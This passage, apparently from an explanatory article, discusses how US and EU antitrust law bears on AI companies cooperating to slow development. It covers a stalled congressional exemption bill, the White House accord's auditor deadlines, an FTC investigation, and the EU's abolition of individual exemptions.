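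The separate bill has made little visible progress. PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the Senate version as referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day the sponsors introduced it. FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists the House version as referred to the House Judiciary Committee. Schiff sits on the Senate committee, but so do Cruz and Hawley, who both attacked the idea of an exemption in September. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

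According to the sponsors' summary, Google and the safety advocacy group Encode support the bill. Google's support fits Ferguson's theory, since a large developer would benefit from permission to slow down with its rivals, but Encode's does not, because Encode doesn't sell AI models. The two may also want different parts of the bill, with Google seeking to protect its models from copying and Encode caring more about dangerous capabilities.

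Congress could allow AI labs to talk to each other without allowing them to agree to slow down. That would address the complaint that lawyers stop researchers from calling their counterparts at other labs, but it would do almost nothing for a company that wants every lab to slow down.

### What the administration did

President Trump's most concrete step after Ferguson spoke was to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all kinds of AI. In an executive order issued the same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition of AI.

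The accord is a set of voluntary commitments. The White House announced deadlines for them on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

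The president's signature does not give the companies an antitrust exemption. The oil companies lost in 1940 because official encouragement did not replace the procedure Congress had created, and the same reasoning would apply here. The accord could lead to protection under section 708, but only if officials and companies followed that law's steps for making an agreement.

The companies probably do not need an exemption for what they have promised so far. Each can set up its own safety team and hire its own auditor without limiting what it sells. The minimum standards might raise an antitrust question if the companies wrote them together and used them to hold back products or exclude a rival. Standards that the government wrote and imposed would carry much less antitrust risk.

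The deadlines give Amodei part of what he wanted. Outside auditors could eventually help check whether companies were keeping a promise to slow down, although an annual audit of internal controls would reveal less than having evaluators work inside the company every day. But neither the safety teams nor the auditors would limit how fast capabilities grow. The administration has so far preferred to have each company manage its own risks, which also avoids most of the antitrust problem.

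Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms*, reported on 30 September that the FTC was investigating whether leading AI companies had deceived or harmed consumers. The investigation therefore seems to belong to the agency's consumer protection work rather than its antitrust work. It also fits Ferguson's promise in April to pursue deceptive claims about AI.

An investigation does not grant an exemption, and this one could make companies more cautious about cooperating. If the FTC demanded internal documents about safety, it might learn what the companies had said to each other about slowing down. A company that exaggerated its safety precautions could also face a deception case, even if it had made no agreement with its rivals.

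Ferguson's Georgetown remarks remain his clearest public statement on the exemption. In a speech three days later, he defended the FTC's role in antitrust enforcement. The Banks–Schiff bill would reduce that role in cases involving AI slowdowns.

### Why Brussels has no waiver to give

An American exemption would not apply in Europe, where, as Constantin noted, the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Before then, companies could ask the European Commission to approve in advance an agreement that restricted competition. In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models. It accepted that customers would save on electricity and that society would benefit from less pollution. AI companies might have used that decision as a precedent for an agreement to stop developing their most dangerous models.

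EU law still allows agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, but companies now have to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify. They must show that customers receive a fair share of the benefits, that the restrictions are indispensable and that enough competition remains. If they are wrong, the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue, and customers can sue for damages in national courts.

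The Commission can still publish guidance or exempt a whole category of agreements. Constantin writes that its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability. A similar one for AI safety would help companies that wanted a common test. It probably would not cover an agreement on pace, because the sustainability safe harbour covers only standards that do not significantly raise prices or reduce quality.
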